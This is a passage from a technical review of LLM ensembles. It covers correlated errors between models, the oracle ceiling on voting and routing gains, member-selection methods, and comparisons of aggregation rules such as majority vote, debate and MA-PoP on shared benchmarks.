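Mixing families lowered the correlation between the two models' errors with both probes but barely changed how often both models failed. With the logistic probe, shared failures rose slightly. One reason is that two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average.

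Without those two families, the logistic probe gave the same rate of shared failures, 8.4%, for same-family and mixed pairs. With the mass-mean probe, the rate was still lower for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular models and claims mattered far more than whether the families differed.

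The study has limits as evidence about pools. A true-or-false claim allows only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. On a ten-option question, models from different families might choose different wrong answers. The family comparison also uses probe readings from inside the models rather than their written answers. The formula covers only two models, and correlation can matter more in a large pool, where accurate voting depends on many errors cancelling out.

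### What shared errors mean for panels of judges

Developers often use one model to grade another, or a panel of models to grade many. This works only if the judges notice the graded models' mistakes. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate Helm model from each of several developers as a judge and used its answers as the key. Mistakes in the key distorted the grades, as they did with Ai and colleagues' provisional key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

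That experiment used single judges. A panel's majority vote would have the same bias wherever most members share a mistake, and adding judges would not remove it. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much independent information as two. Their own results suggest that agreement between two models is a weak check. On average, the less accurate model disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

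Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well résumés matched job descriptions. They compared a sample of the scores with human ratings and found that the errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company had no clear effect on the correlation. The 0.65 figure probably overstates how strongly the models' own errors are correlated, because a mistaken human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

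In a simulation based on these scores, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can be far from independent.

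In another simulation, each firm could hire one person. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' judgements overlapped more than those of randomly chosen models, so accuracy again mattered more than variety.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in text answers, depending on the set of claims. It misses mistakes where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

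### When the most accurate models are the best choice

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if models' errors were independent, the best pool of any given size for yes-or-no questions would consist of the most accurate models. The result assumes that every model beats chance and that the aggregation rule combines their answers optimally.

The proof uses garbling, an idea from Blackwell's theorem. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time and another 40%. Reversing a random third of the better model's answers would make it wrong on 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 40% of questions, the same as the weaker model. Anyone with the better model's answers could therefore imitate the weaker model by adding noise, so replacing the weaker model with the better one can never hurt.

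The argument fails when errors are correlated. A weaker model whose errors are unrelated to the pool's can then be more useful than a stronger model that makes the same errors as the pool. The paper measures usefulness by mutual information, or how much the models' answers reduce uncertainty about the truth. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and an answer from a model that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits.

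If a model is equally likely to err whether the truth is "yes" or "no", and the same holds for the pool's errors together, the information gained by adding it to a pool is

information about the truth − overlap in answers + overlap in errors

where each overlap is the mutual information between the new model and the pool. The last term has a plus sign because the overlap in answers includes some dependence that does not reduce what the new answer reveals about the truth.

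The table applies the formula to four invented candidates for a pool that contains one model with 80% accuracy. All values are in bits.

| Candidate | Information about the truth | Overlap in answers | Overlap in errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the first model | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 80% accurate, error correlation 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 75% accurate, independent errors | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
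| 80% accurate, independent errors | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The independent model with 75% accuracy adds over five times as much information as the more accurate model with correlated errors. But pairing it with the 80% model would leave accuracy at 80%, because the best rule would still follow the 80% model whenever the two disagreed. The second model affects decisions only once the pool includes other models.

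### Choosing members by mutual information

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* turns this into a selection method:

1. Collect every candidate's answers to a set of labelled yes-or-no questions.
2. Start the pool with the model whose answers carry the most information about the truth.
3. Estimate how much information each remaining model would add to the current pool, by counting how often each combination of answers occurs.
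4. Add the model with the largest gain, and repeat from step 3 until the pool is full.
5. For a new question, find the labelled questions where the pool gave the same pattern of answers, and return the truth that was more common among them.

The researchers tested this on 4,183 medical questions from MedMCQA. They turned each question into two statements, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and asked 12 models whether each was true. They used 80% of the statements to choose the pool and estimate the patterns, and the rest for testing.

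With five members, the method's pool had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a pool of the five most accurate models. In one run, the method selected GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ranking by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models in the pool. GPT-5-chat's own error rate in that run was 16.9%, so the selected pool was probably only about half a point better than its best member.

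A version that left out the overlap in errors gave too much weight to variety. The second model it selected was Llama 3.1 8B, which had 66.0% accuracy, and the version's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. This fits Li and colleagues' regression, in which variety helped but quality usually mattered more.

Family made a clearer difference in this study than in Gorbett and colleagues' study. On MedMCQA, correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. These are correlations between hidden scores in a statistical model of the errors. They are higher than correlations between the errors themselves, so they can't be compared directly with Gorbett and colleagues' figures.

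The statistical model also gives a limit for very large pools. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the error rate of even the best rule cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models with 80% accuracy, the limit is 16.6% when ρ is 0.75 and 10.5% when ρ is 0.45. Under these assumptions, mixing families could eventually help a large pool a good deal, even though it barely reduced the shared failures of Gorbett and colleagues' pairs.

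In practice, larger pools soon did worse. On 10,000 statements made from MMLU questions, the error rate was 14.1% with six models and about 17.1% with all 13. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 (2¹³) patterns of answers, but the method had only 8,000 labelled statements to learn from, so many patterns were rare or absent. The method therefore suits small pools and tasks with thousands of labelled examples.

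### Choosing members that suit the summarizing model

In a mixture of agents, the model that writes the final answer also draws on its own knowledge. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* that the models that propose answers should complement this summarizing model as well as one another.

They show why with an artificial example. The summarizing model and two of the proposers each hold one binary digit, and the right answer is "yes" if an odd number of the three digits are 1. Each of these proposers is right only half the time alone, and the two agree with each other 90% of the time, so they look useless and redundant. Two other proposers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Choosing by accuracy, disagreement or mutual information with the right answer would select the second pair, which gives 80% accuracy.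 The first pair would give 100%, because the summarizing model holds the third digit. As in Chu and Shen's connector task, the pieces of evidence are useful only when combined.

Testing every possible team would take too many calls to the summarizing model, so Zhang and colleagues propose three cheaper methods:

- Model-first greedy builds the team one proposer at a time. It runs the summarizing model with each candidate added, keeps the model that helps most and then picks that model's best prompt.
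- Truth-prediction greedy trains a small classifier to predict the right answer from the proposers' answers, and chooses the team whose answers make the best predictions. It never calls the summarizing model.
- Oracle-surrogate greedy measures how often the summarizing model is right when none, one, two or more of the proposals are right. It then uses those rates to estimate how well each team would do.

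The experiments used eight models with five prompts each, which gave 40 possible proposers. They used 400 labelled questions to choose among them. The table shows the summarizing model's accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), causal reasoning (CLadder) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Proposals given to the summarizing model | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the most accurate model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
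| The five most accurate proposers | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| One from each of the eight models | 58.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| Five chosen by truth prediction | 61.1% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| Five chosen by oracle surrogate | 60.7% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Five chosen by model-first greedy | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| All 40 | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

The team chosen by model-first greedy did best among the five-proposer teams on AIME and CLadder, but choosing it took 16,000 calls to the summarizing model. Oracle-surrogate greedy took only 1,200 calls, and its team did best on MMLU-Pro. Both methods required new measurements for each summarizing model, because a team that suited one did not necessarily suit another.

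The large gain on AIME is less impressive than it looks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model there, scored between 46% and 50% alone. When Aya, which scored about 25% alone, summarized five Gemini proposals, the result scored only 34.9%, so returning a Gemini answer unchanged would have been better. The 34.9% figure is also hard to trust, because the same baseline scores 76.6% in a comparison with teams of four, although the paper says that the baseline's score does not depend on team size.

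A plain vote over all 40 proposers scored 62.7% on AIME, 79.5% on CLadder and 74.7% on MMLU-Pro. The team of five carefully selected proposers therefore came close to the accuracy of the full vote, but did not consistently beat it.

### Choosing members without an answer key

The selection methods above need labelled questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests whether ordinary conversation can reveal which models will fail together. Its idea is that models which build their text in similar ways may also make similar mistakes. The researchers collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared each pair of models in four steps:

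1. Compress a response from each model separately, then compress the two joined together. If the joined text takes up much less space than the two separate files, the responses share many patterns.
2. Shuffle the bytes of each response and repeat the measurement. Shuffling keeps the length and the mix of characters but destroys their order.
3. Use the shuffled results to predict the original distance, and keep only the part that they cannot explain.
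4. Average this remainder over all the prompts.

A high score means that two models organise their text differently. On ten benchmarks, pairs with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers when the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for how much their responses differed in meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes when the researchers controlled for accuracy and this score, so models can express different ideas in conversation and still share mistakes on a test.

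They then examined all 501,942 possible five-model teams and selected the 200 with the most varied text by this measure. They compared these with other teams of similar accuracy, using a majority vote in which a team gave an answer only if at least three of its five models agreed.

| Per 100 questions | Selected teams | Teams of equal ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, average of ten benchmarks | 72.4 | 71.6 | +0.8 |
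| Wrong answers, average of ten benchmarks | 11.4 | 12.7 | −1.3 |
| Right answers, GPQA-Diamond | 79.2 | 76.6 | +2.6 |
| Wrong answers, GPQA-Diamond | 7.3 | 9.3 | −2.0 |
| Right answers, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2 | 12.4 | −1.2 |
| Wrong answers, Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7 | 47.0 | −4.3 |

The selected teams gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on all but Humanity's Last Exam. Their members agreed less often on that exam, so the teams left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. This removed over three times as many wrong answers as right ones, which would be an advantage if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

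This is cleaner evidence for variety than most comparisons provide, because the researchers matched the teams on ability and chose them without looking at any benchmark answers. But selecting for variety gained only 1.2 points over teams of equal ability, while using each team's best member instead of the vote would have gained 6.6. The selected teams scored 78.1% when the most common answer won even with fewer than three votes, and their best members scored 84.7% alone. The researchers identified each best member using a separate half of the questions, so anyone with a similar labelled sample could have done the same.

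## How far above its best member can a pool go?

A majority vote, a weighted vote and a router all return an answer that some member of the pool gave, so they are wrong whenever every member is wrong. If β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong, no rule of this kind can have accuracy above 1 − β, the pool's oracle accuracy.

### The largest possible gain

Chen uses this ceiling to work out how much a pool can gain over its best member. If the best member's accuracy is a, the largest possible gain is

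(1 − β) − a = (1 − a) − β

or the share of questions the best member misses minus the share that every member misses. If the best member scores 85% and the whole pool fails on 5% of the questions, the best member misses 15% and the other models can correct at most 10 points of that. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, state the same identity.

A pool with a low β can still gain little over its best member. If β is 2%, the pool's ceiling is 98%, so when the best member already scores 96%, no vote or router can add more than 2 points.

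Chen credits the idea to Ludmila Kuncheva's 2004 book *Combining Pattern Classifiers*, which describes an imaginary "oracle" combiner that is right whenever at least one member is right. Kuncheva and colleagues had published limits on the accuracy of majority votes a year earlier.

### Why pairwise correlations cannot reveal β

Studies of shared errors usually report how often pairs of models fail together. Chen shows that with three or more models, these figures do not determine β. Suppose models X, Y and Z each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the errors of every pair are independent, so any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. There are still several possible values of β:

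- **β = 0.** Divide the questions into four equal groups. All three models are right in the first group. In the other groups exactly two are wrong: X and Y, then X and Z, then Y and Z.
- **β = 1/8.** The three models' errors are like three separate coin tosses, so all three are wrong on ½ × ½ × ½ of the questions.
- **β = 1/4.** Divide the questions into four equal groups again. All three models are wrong in the first group. In the other groups only one is wrong: X, then Y, then Z.

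In both grouped cases, each model is wrong in two of the four groups, and each pair of models is wrong together in one. The accuracies and pairwise correlations are therefore identical in all three cases, but combining the models gives very different results.

| All-wrong rate (β) | Ceiling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

The pool with the highest ceiling gets the fewest questions right by voting. When β is 0, two wrong models outvote the right one on three-quarters of the questions. When β is 1/4, many of the models' errors fall on the same questions, and the vote is right on all the others. β therefore sets an upper limit on the vote's accuracy but doesn't predict how close the vote will come to it.

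### How often every model fails

Chen measured β in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Some tests used only part of the pool. In the coding test, for example, 18 models wrote programs for competition problems, and Chen ran each program on a set of test cases.

| | MATH-500 | Competitive programming | GPQA Diamond, multiple choice |
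|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Questions every model missed | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| β | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| 95% interval for β | 3.0% to 8.1% | 2.6% to 17.6% | 0% to 3% |
| Best member | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Ceiling | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

On MATH-500, the best member missed 16.4% of the questions, and on about a third of those, every other model was wrong too. The share of questions that every model missed, β, was similar on a harder set of mathematics problems, at 4.4% (13 of 298).

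The intervals are wide because the estimates depend on few questions. One more unsolved programming problem would have raised β by 1.6 points. The intervals can still show whether a combining rule is worth building. The lower end for MATH-500 is 3.0%, which puts the ceiling at 97.0%. If the best member's score is accurate, no vote or router is likely to gain more than 13.4 points.

Grading faults can inflate β, because they can make every model appear to fail on the same question. Chen guarded against this on the coding test by keeping only the problems whose known correct solution passed the grader, which left 63 of 140. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) shows how large such faults can be. Four Gemma 4 models answered 51,689 questions, and a judge model found no fully correct response to 17.0% of them. But on MMLU, a 256-token limit cut off 65% of the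 responses. The judge also accepted only 58.3% of the largest model's MMLU responses, although 82.1% of that model's readable answers matched the answer key.

### Why the whole pool fails more often than its pairs suggest

Chen also tested whether a standard statistical model could predict β from the language models' accuracies and pairwise correlations. It assigns each language model a hidden score on each question. Part of the score is shared by all the language models and reflects how easy the question is, and the rest is specific to each language model. A language model fails a question when its score falls below a threshold.

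For MATH-500, this method predicts a β of 2.1%. The observed β is 5.2%, about 2.5 times the prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). On the coding test, the observed β is 3.1 times the prediction (1.5 to 6.2). Giving every pair of models its own correlation raises the MATH-500 prediction only to 2.3%.

The calculation needs correlations between the hidden scores, which average 0.78 on MATH-500. An earlier version of Chen's analysis instead used correlations between the models' right-or-wrong results, which average 0.53. This made the observed rate appear to be 32 times the predicted rate.

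The gap also grows with the pool. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models, the prediction was accurate for pairs, but the observed rate rose steadily to 2.5 times the prediction for the full pool. Chen explains this by supposing that some questions are beyond every model. Suppose all models fail on 5% of the questions, and each fails independently on 20% of the rest. With m models,

β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵐ

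which is 8.8% for two models and 5.03% for five. More models bring β closer to 5% but never below it. In the hidden-score method, by contrast, each model has at least a small chance of success on every question, so the predicted β keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows.

A problem that needs a technique no model has learned would have this effect, and so would a mistake in the answer key. Neither shows up clearly in pairwise figures, because two models often fail together on ordinary hard questions too. For MATH-500, the ceiling estimated from pairwise figures would have been about 98%, but the actual ceiling was 94.8%.

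### How multiple choice hides shared failures

The β of zero on GPQA Diamond depends on the question format. Chen gave 18 models the same science questions without the answer options. On the 79 questions with complete results, β was near 0 with the options. Without them, all 18 models failed the same 10 questions, so β was 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%).

A panel of five models graded the free responses by majority vote. Requiring all five judges to accept a response raises β to 24.1%, and requiring only one lowers it to 3.8%. The true rate may be higher than 12.7%, because the questions without complete results were harder.

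Guessing explains much of the difference. With four options, at least one of 18 independent guessers is nearly always right. Without options, a blind guess is almost never right, so a question that no model can solve adds to β. More options make a lucky guess less likely. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, all 15 models in a smaller pool failed on 6 of 200 questions.

Some of the contrast between Chen's multiple-choice result and the free-response result may come from the size of the pool, because the first used 52 models and the second used 18. If a misleading question leaves each model a 10% chance of choosing the right option, 18 independent models will all miss it 15% of the time, but 52 will do so only 0.4% of the time.

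Results from multiple-choice tests alone can overstate the possible gain. Suppose every model has to guess on 10% of the questions, and at least one always guesses right. The oracle gets all 10 percentage points, while a rule that cannot separate right guesses from wrong ones gets about 2.5 if the guesses are spread evenly over four options. A large gap between a vote and the oracle is therefore weak evidence that a better rule could close it.

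This affects the 98.4% oracle accuracy on Colombian law and the results in *RE-PRESENT* (2026), which compares ways of combining models on seven multiple-choice tests. The equally weighted log-linear pool, which chooses the same answers as the product rule, had the highest average accuracy of the rules that use a single round of answers. It scored 80.3% with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 86.7% with models of 14 to 32 billion. The oracle scored 92.9% and 95.4%, which is 12.6 and 8.7 points higher, but some of that difference must be luck.

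### More samples raise the ceiling

Luck affects open-ended questions too, because a model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) points out in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* that routers therefore have a lower ceiling than votes. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. A router must choose one before either answers, so it is right half the time. The oracle sees both answers and finds a right one 75% of the time if the attempts are independent.

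Teng-Ruei Chen calculated both ceilings using 11 open models that each answered every question 30 times. Assuming the attempts were independent, the oracle's ceiling was higher than the other by 0.4 points on GSM8K (school word problems), 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond.

For the same reason, taking more answers from each model can lower β. Fowler and colleagues, most of whom work at the routing company Martian, estimated the following averages for 21 models on 16 benchmarks:

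| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% |
| Best model for each question, chosen before it answers | 88.8% |
| Perfect judge choosing among one answer per model | 91.7% |
| Perfect judge choosing among ten answers per model | 95.2% |

The last row requires 210 answers per question and a judge that never makes a mistake. Such a judge is most realistic for programming, where thorough tests can identify a working program. For most other questions, extra samples make the pool more likely to contain a right answer but don't make that answer easier to recognise.

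### How much of the gain routers capture

Josef Chen, who ran the 67-model study, also tested four routers on a pool of 15 models and a mix of easier tests. The most successful router chose a model based on the question's wording and subject. It scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best member, which is 9% of the possible gain. The interval for that share runs from −67% to 50%, so the router may have been worse than the best member. Two others were less accurate than the best member. The fourth, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, picked the best member for every question and so gained nothing.

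Chen did not train routers for the 67-model pool, but larger studies have also found small gains. Shihab and colleagues' best router, choosing among eight small models from six families, gained 1.4 to 2.6 points on four tests out of a possible 9.7 to 30.7, capturing 7.5% to 14.4% of the possible gain. Lucky guesses cannot explain all of the shortfall, because the router captured the smallest share on GSM8K, the only one of the four tests without answer options.

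In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best differed by only 0.2 points on average, and even the best setup remained 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ceiling, depending on the benchmark. When they replaced each model's single result on one benchmark with the majority of ten attempts, the ceiling fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck between attempts accounted for little of the gap there.

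Lu and colleagues conclude that routers learn which models are generally strong but not which questions are exceptions. On 14% of the questions in the same benchmark, at most three of the nine models were right, and those questions accounted for 65% of the gap. Training on ten times as many questions and using larger networks to process them raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with 20 small models. On questions that at most three models answered correctly, one of the leading routers chose a model with the correct answer 24.6% of the time. Picking one of the 20 at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

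These results leave open whether other rules could capture the remaining gain. A router uses only the question, while a vote or a judge also uses the answers and how far they agree. In Chen's matched-quality test, for instance, a plain vote over different models beat a vote over samples from the best model by 2.7 points.

### Rules that can exceed the ceiling

The ceiling applies only to rules that return one of the members' answers. The title of Chen's paper includes mixture of agents, but the ceiling does not cover a model that writes its own answer, because that answer may be one that no member proposed. Agents in a debate can also reach a new answer by changing their arguments.

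Pooling probabilities can exceed the ceiling as well, because an option can win without being any model's first choice. Suppose one model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%, and another gives them 5%, 50% and 45%. The first model answers A and the second answers B. The product rule and the linear pool both choose C, with probabilities of 80% and 45% respectively. If C is right, both rules correctly answer a question that both models missed.

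*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on newly written answers. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, read four candidate solutions to each competition mathematics problem, all from the same model, and then wrote its own. As a control, it also solved each problem again without seeing any candidates.

| Right candidates among the four | New answer after reading them | Fresh attempt | Plain vote |
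|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four candidate answers were wrong, the model that read them still found the right answer 15.5% of the time, which no vote could have done. But it did better when it answered without reading them. On one of the two tests, 85% of its wrong answers after reading the candidates matched one of them, compared with 37% when it had not read them. A correct answer that no member proposed therefore does not prove that the model combined the members' ideas, because it may have solved the problem on its own.

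A model can combine wrong candidates into a right answer when they contain the right pieces. Farmanfarmaian built a task in which the answer was the sum of two numbers, each given in a different wrong candidate. The model was right 76.7% of the time with the candidates and never without them. Members of a mixed pool could hold such separate pieces, but this experiment used copies of one small model. The main comparison also covered only 60 problems, and when every candidate was wrong, the two methods differed on only about 20 of them.

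Training might help a model make better use of wrong candidates. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a model rewarded during training for correct final answers. This training is meant to teach it to recognise a correct candidate and, when there is none, to write a correct solution itself.

There is less evidence that debates reach answers no agent initially proposed. *MAD-Fact* (2025), a study of debates about the factual accuracy of long texts, describes a case in which all three agents began with the wrong answer. One changed its answer in the second round, and the group eventually agreed on the right one. In logic puzzles, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but that doing so had the strongest positive association with final accuracy. Neither result includes a comparison with a fresh attempt, so the agents may have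 succeeded just by trying again.

The theory that favours debate does not predict such recoveries either. It assumes that at least one agent's first response already points towards the truth, according to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026). In Zhang and colleagues' debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the mixed pair usually failed when each model had also failed in debates with copies of itself.

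Debate can also remove right answers the pool already had. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared a group of three agents that debated each other with a group of three that reconsidered their answers alone. Debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer. After twelve rounds, the debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the agents working alone. The debating agents were then nearly always right or wrong together, so choosing among their final answers can add almost nothing. Keeping their first answers as well would preserve any right ones that the debate removed.

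## Which rule does best on the same pool?

Most studies test two or three aggregation rules on their own choice of models and questions, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the MA-PoP method for multiplying models' probabilities, compared most of the main rules on the same six multiple-choice tests and five small models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families.

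The majority vote used one answer per model. The repeated-sample vote, the two weighted rules and MA-PoP used five per model. One weighted rule is Inverse Surprising Popularity, which needs no labels, and the other is a log-linear pool that learns a weight for each model from labelled questions. The debates had four designs, each run at two, three and five rounds, and the table gives the best of these twelve versions on each test.

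| Rule | Professional medicine | Formal logic | Sentence completion | Common sense | Preferred response | Medical entrance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 272 | 126 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | |
| Best member, one answer | 80.2% | 58.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 69.7% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 61.9% | 80.3% | 85.3% | 56.3% | 61.7% | 71.7% |
| Repeated-sample vote | 86.0% | 70.8% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 74.0% |
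| Best of twelve debates | 87.5% | 71.4% | 84.0% | 86.3% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 75.1% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 86.4% | 64.3% | 82.7% | 86.0% | 56.7% | 63.7% | 73.3% |
| Log-linear pool, learned weights | 85.7% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 53.7% | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| MA-PoP | 87.9% | 73.7% | 84.3% | 88.0% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 76.3% |

MA-PoP led on all six tests and beat the best member by 1.7 to 14.9 points. The majority vote fell below the best member on sentence completion, where Gemma scored 83% but Llama and Mistral scored 63% and 64%.

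The debate row overstates how well debate would do in practice, because it uses whichever of the twelve versions won each test, and nobody could know the winner in advance. The best single version, a two-round debate in which every agent reads every other agent's response, averaged 74.2%, almost the same as the repeated-sample vote. On formal logic it scored 70.6%, far above the majority vote's 61.9%, but the repeated-sample vote reached 70.8% without discussion. Debate's advantage over the majority vote may come from having more answers. In their study of small models, Ferreira and colleagues also found that weighting votes by accuracy widened the vote's lead over debate, from 1.0 to 1.4 points for three-model teams and from 2.2 to 3.4 for pairs.

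MA-PoP is the special case of the log-linear pool in which every weight is one, and both used the same calibrated probabilities. The log-linear pool could therefore never do worse than MA-PoP if its weights were ideal, but the learned weights averaged 3 points lower and fell below the best member on two tests, probably because the training set of 245 questions was too small to learn them reliably. Zhang and colleagues caution that MA-PoP's lead over this pool is not evidence that the models' knowledge is independent.

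### How much the lead is worth

MA-PoP beats the next-best rule by about one question each on professional medicine, sentence completion and preferred response, two on formal logic, three on medical entrance and four on common sense. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of about one point for most results, but this is the variation between three runs on the same questions. It doesn't include how much the results could vary with a different sample of questions.

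For a rule that scores 64.7% on 300 questions, that sampling error is

√(0.647 × 0.353 / 300) = 2.8 points

as one standard error. On the 126 formal logic questions, it is 3.9 points. Every one of the six leads is smaller than one standard error of MA-PoP's own score.

Comparing two rules question by question is more precise, because both face the same hard questions. Even so, a lead of four questions is weak evidence. If the rules' results differed on only those four questions, and a fair coin toss decided each one, the same rule would win all four one time in eight.

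The evidence is stronger when the tests are combined. Over all 1,598 questions, MA-PoP got about 35 more right than the repeated-sample vote and about 32 more than the best single version of debate. The uncertainty in these leads depends on how often exactly one of the two rules being compared was right, which the paper doesn't report. If that happened on 10% of the questions, the standard error would be √160, or about 13 questions, and the lead over the repeated-sample vote would be nearly three standard errors. At 20%, it would be just under two. MA-PoP is therefore probably better than the repeated-sample vote on tests like these, but its rank on any single test could easily change with new questions.

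### What the baselines leave out

MA-PoP also had two advantages over the rules it beat. Its calibration network learned from labelled questions, while the plain votes, the debates and Inverse Surprising Popularity used none. MA-PoP also used 25 answers per question, while each member's solo score came from single answers.

Even the paper's fairer baseline, the best model's own calibrated probabilities, may be too weak. It scored 81.7% on common sense, but in a separate experiment Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to copies of Qwen and got 87.7%, almost as high as the full pool's 88.0%. They may have chosen the best model by its single answers, which doesn't guarantee the best probabilities. If the baseline is instead the highest published single-model result on each test, the average gain from pooling falls from 4.6 points to 3.2.

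Much of MA-PoP's lead over the majority vote may come from how it converts responses into probabilities. With five copies of Qwen, where MA-PoP does no multiplication, it averaged 70.8% and the majority vote 66.9%. That 3.9-point gap is nearly as large as the 4.5-point gap in the mixed pool.

### Pools of two, three and four models

Zhang and colleagues' smallest pool contained only Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. With two models, a majority vote is random whenever they disagree, and it averaged 64.5%, less than Qwen alone. The repeated-sample vote averaged 69.1%. MA-PoP averaged 72.3% and led on all six tests.

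Together, this result and the experiments on copies give a cleaner test of multiplication because each row of the next table uses the same method to estimate the probabilities.

| Probabilities used | Professional medicine | Formal logic | Sentence completion | Common sense | Preferred response | Medical entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen only | 82.0% | 64.3% | 81.3% | 87.7% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
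| Llama only | 83.5% | 60.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% | 53.7% | 60.7% |
| Product of both | 85.7% | 65.1% | 79.3% | 86.3% | 55.7% | 61.7% |

On the four tests where the models scored within about 4 points of each other, the product of their calibrated probabilities beat both. On sentence completion and common sense, where Llama scored 9 to 10 points below Qwen, the product did worse than Qwen alone. Several of these differences amount to only a few questions, but the pattern matches the results for voting, where mixing mostly helped when the models had similar accuracy.

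The four-model results are harder to interpret because the paper's description lists the members as Qwen, Falcon, Gemma and Llama, but the rows of its table list Mistral instead of Gemma. This matters on sentence completion, where MA-PoP scored 80.7%. That is 2 points below the best member if the pool included Gemma, but about 2 points above the best member, Qwen, if it included Mistral. The rows are probably right, because Gemma was much stronger than Mistral on this test, and adding it as the fifth model would explain why accuracy rose to 84.3%.

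Zhang and colleagues also tested a pool of larger models (Qwen2.5 32B, Falcon-H1 34B and Gemma 2 27B) on three of the tests.

| Rule | Professional medicine | Sentence completion | Medical entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member, one answer | 91.9% | 88.7% | 68.3% |
| Majority vote | 93.4% | 88.3% | 68.7% |
| Repeated-sample vote | 93.8% | 88.7% | 69.3% |
| Best of twelve debates | 94.5% | 90.3% | 68.7% |
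| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 92.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% |
| MA-PoP | 95.6% | 90.7% | 70.7% |

MA-PoP's lead over the next-best rule was again one to three questions. Its average gain over the best member was 2.7 points, about half the 5.5 points it gained on the same tests with the small models. The larger models may have more knowledge in common, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the smaller gain could also be because this pool had three members instead of five.

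### What the rules cost

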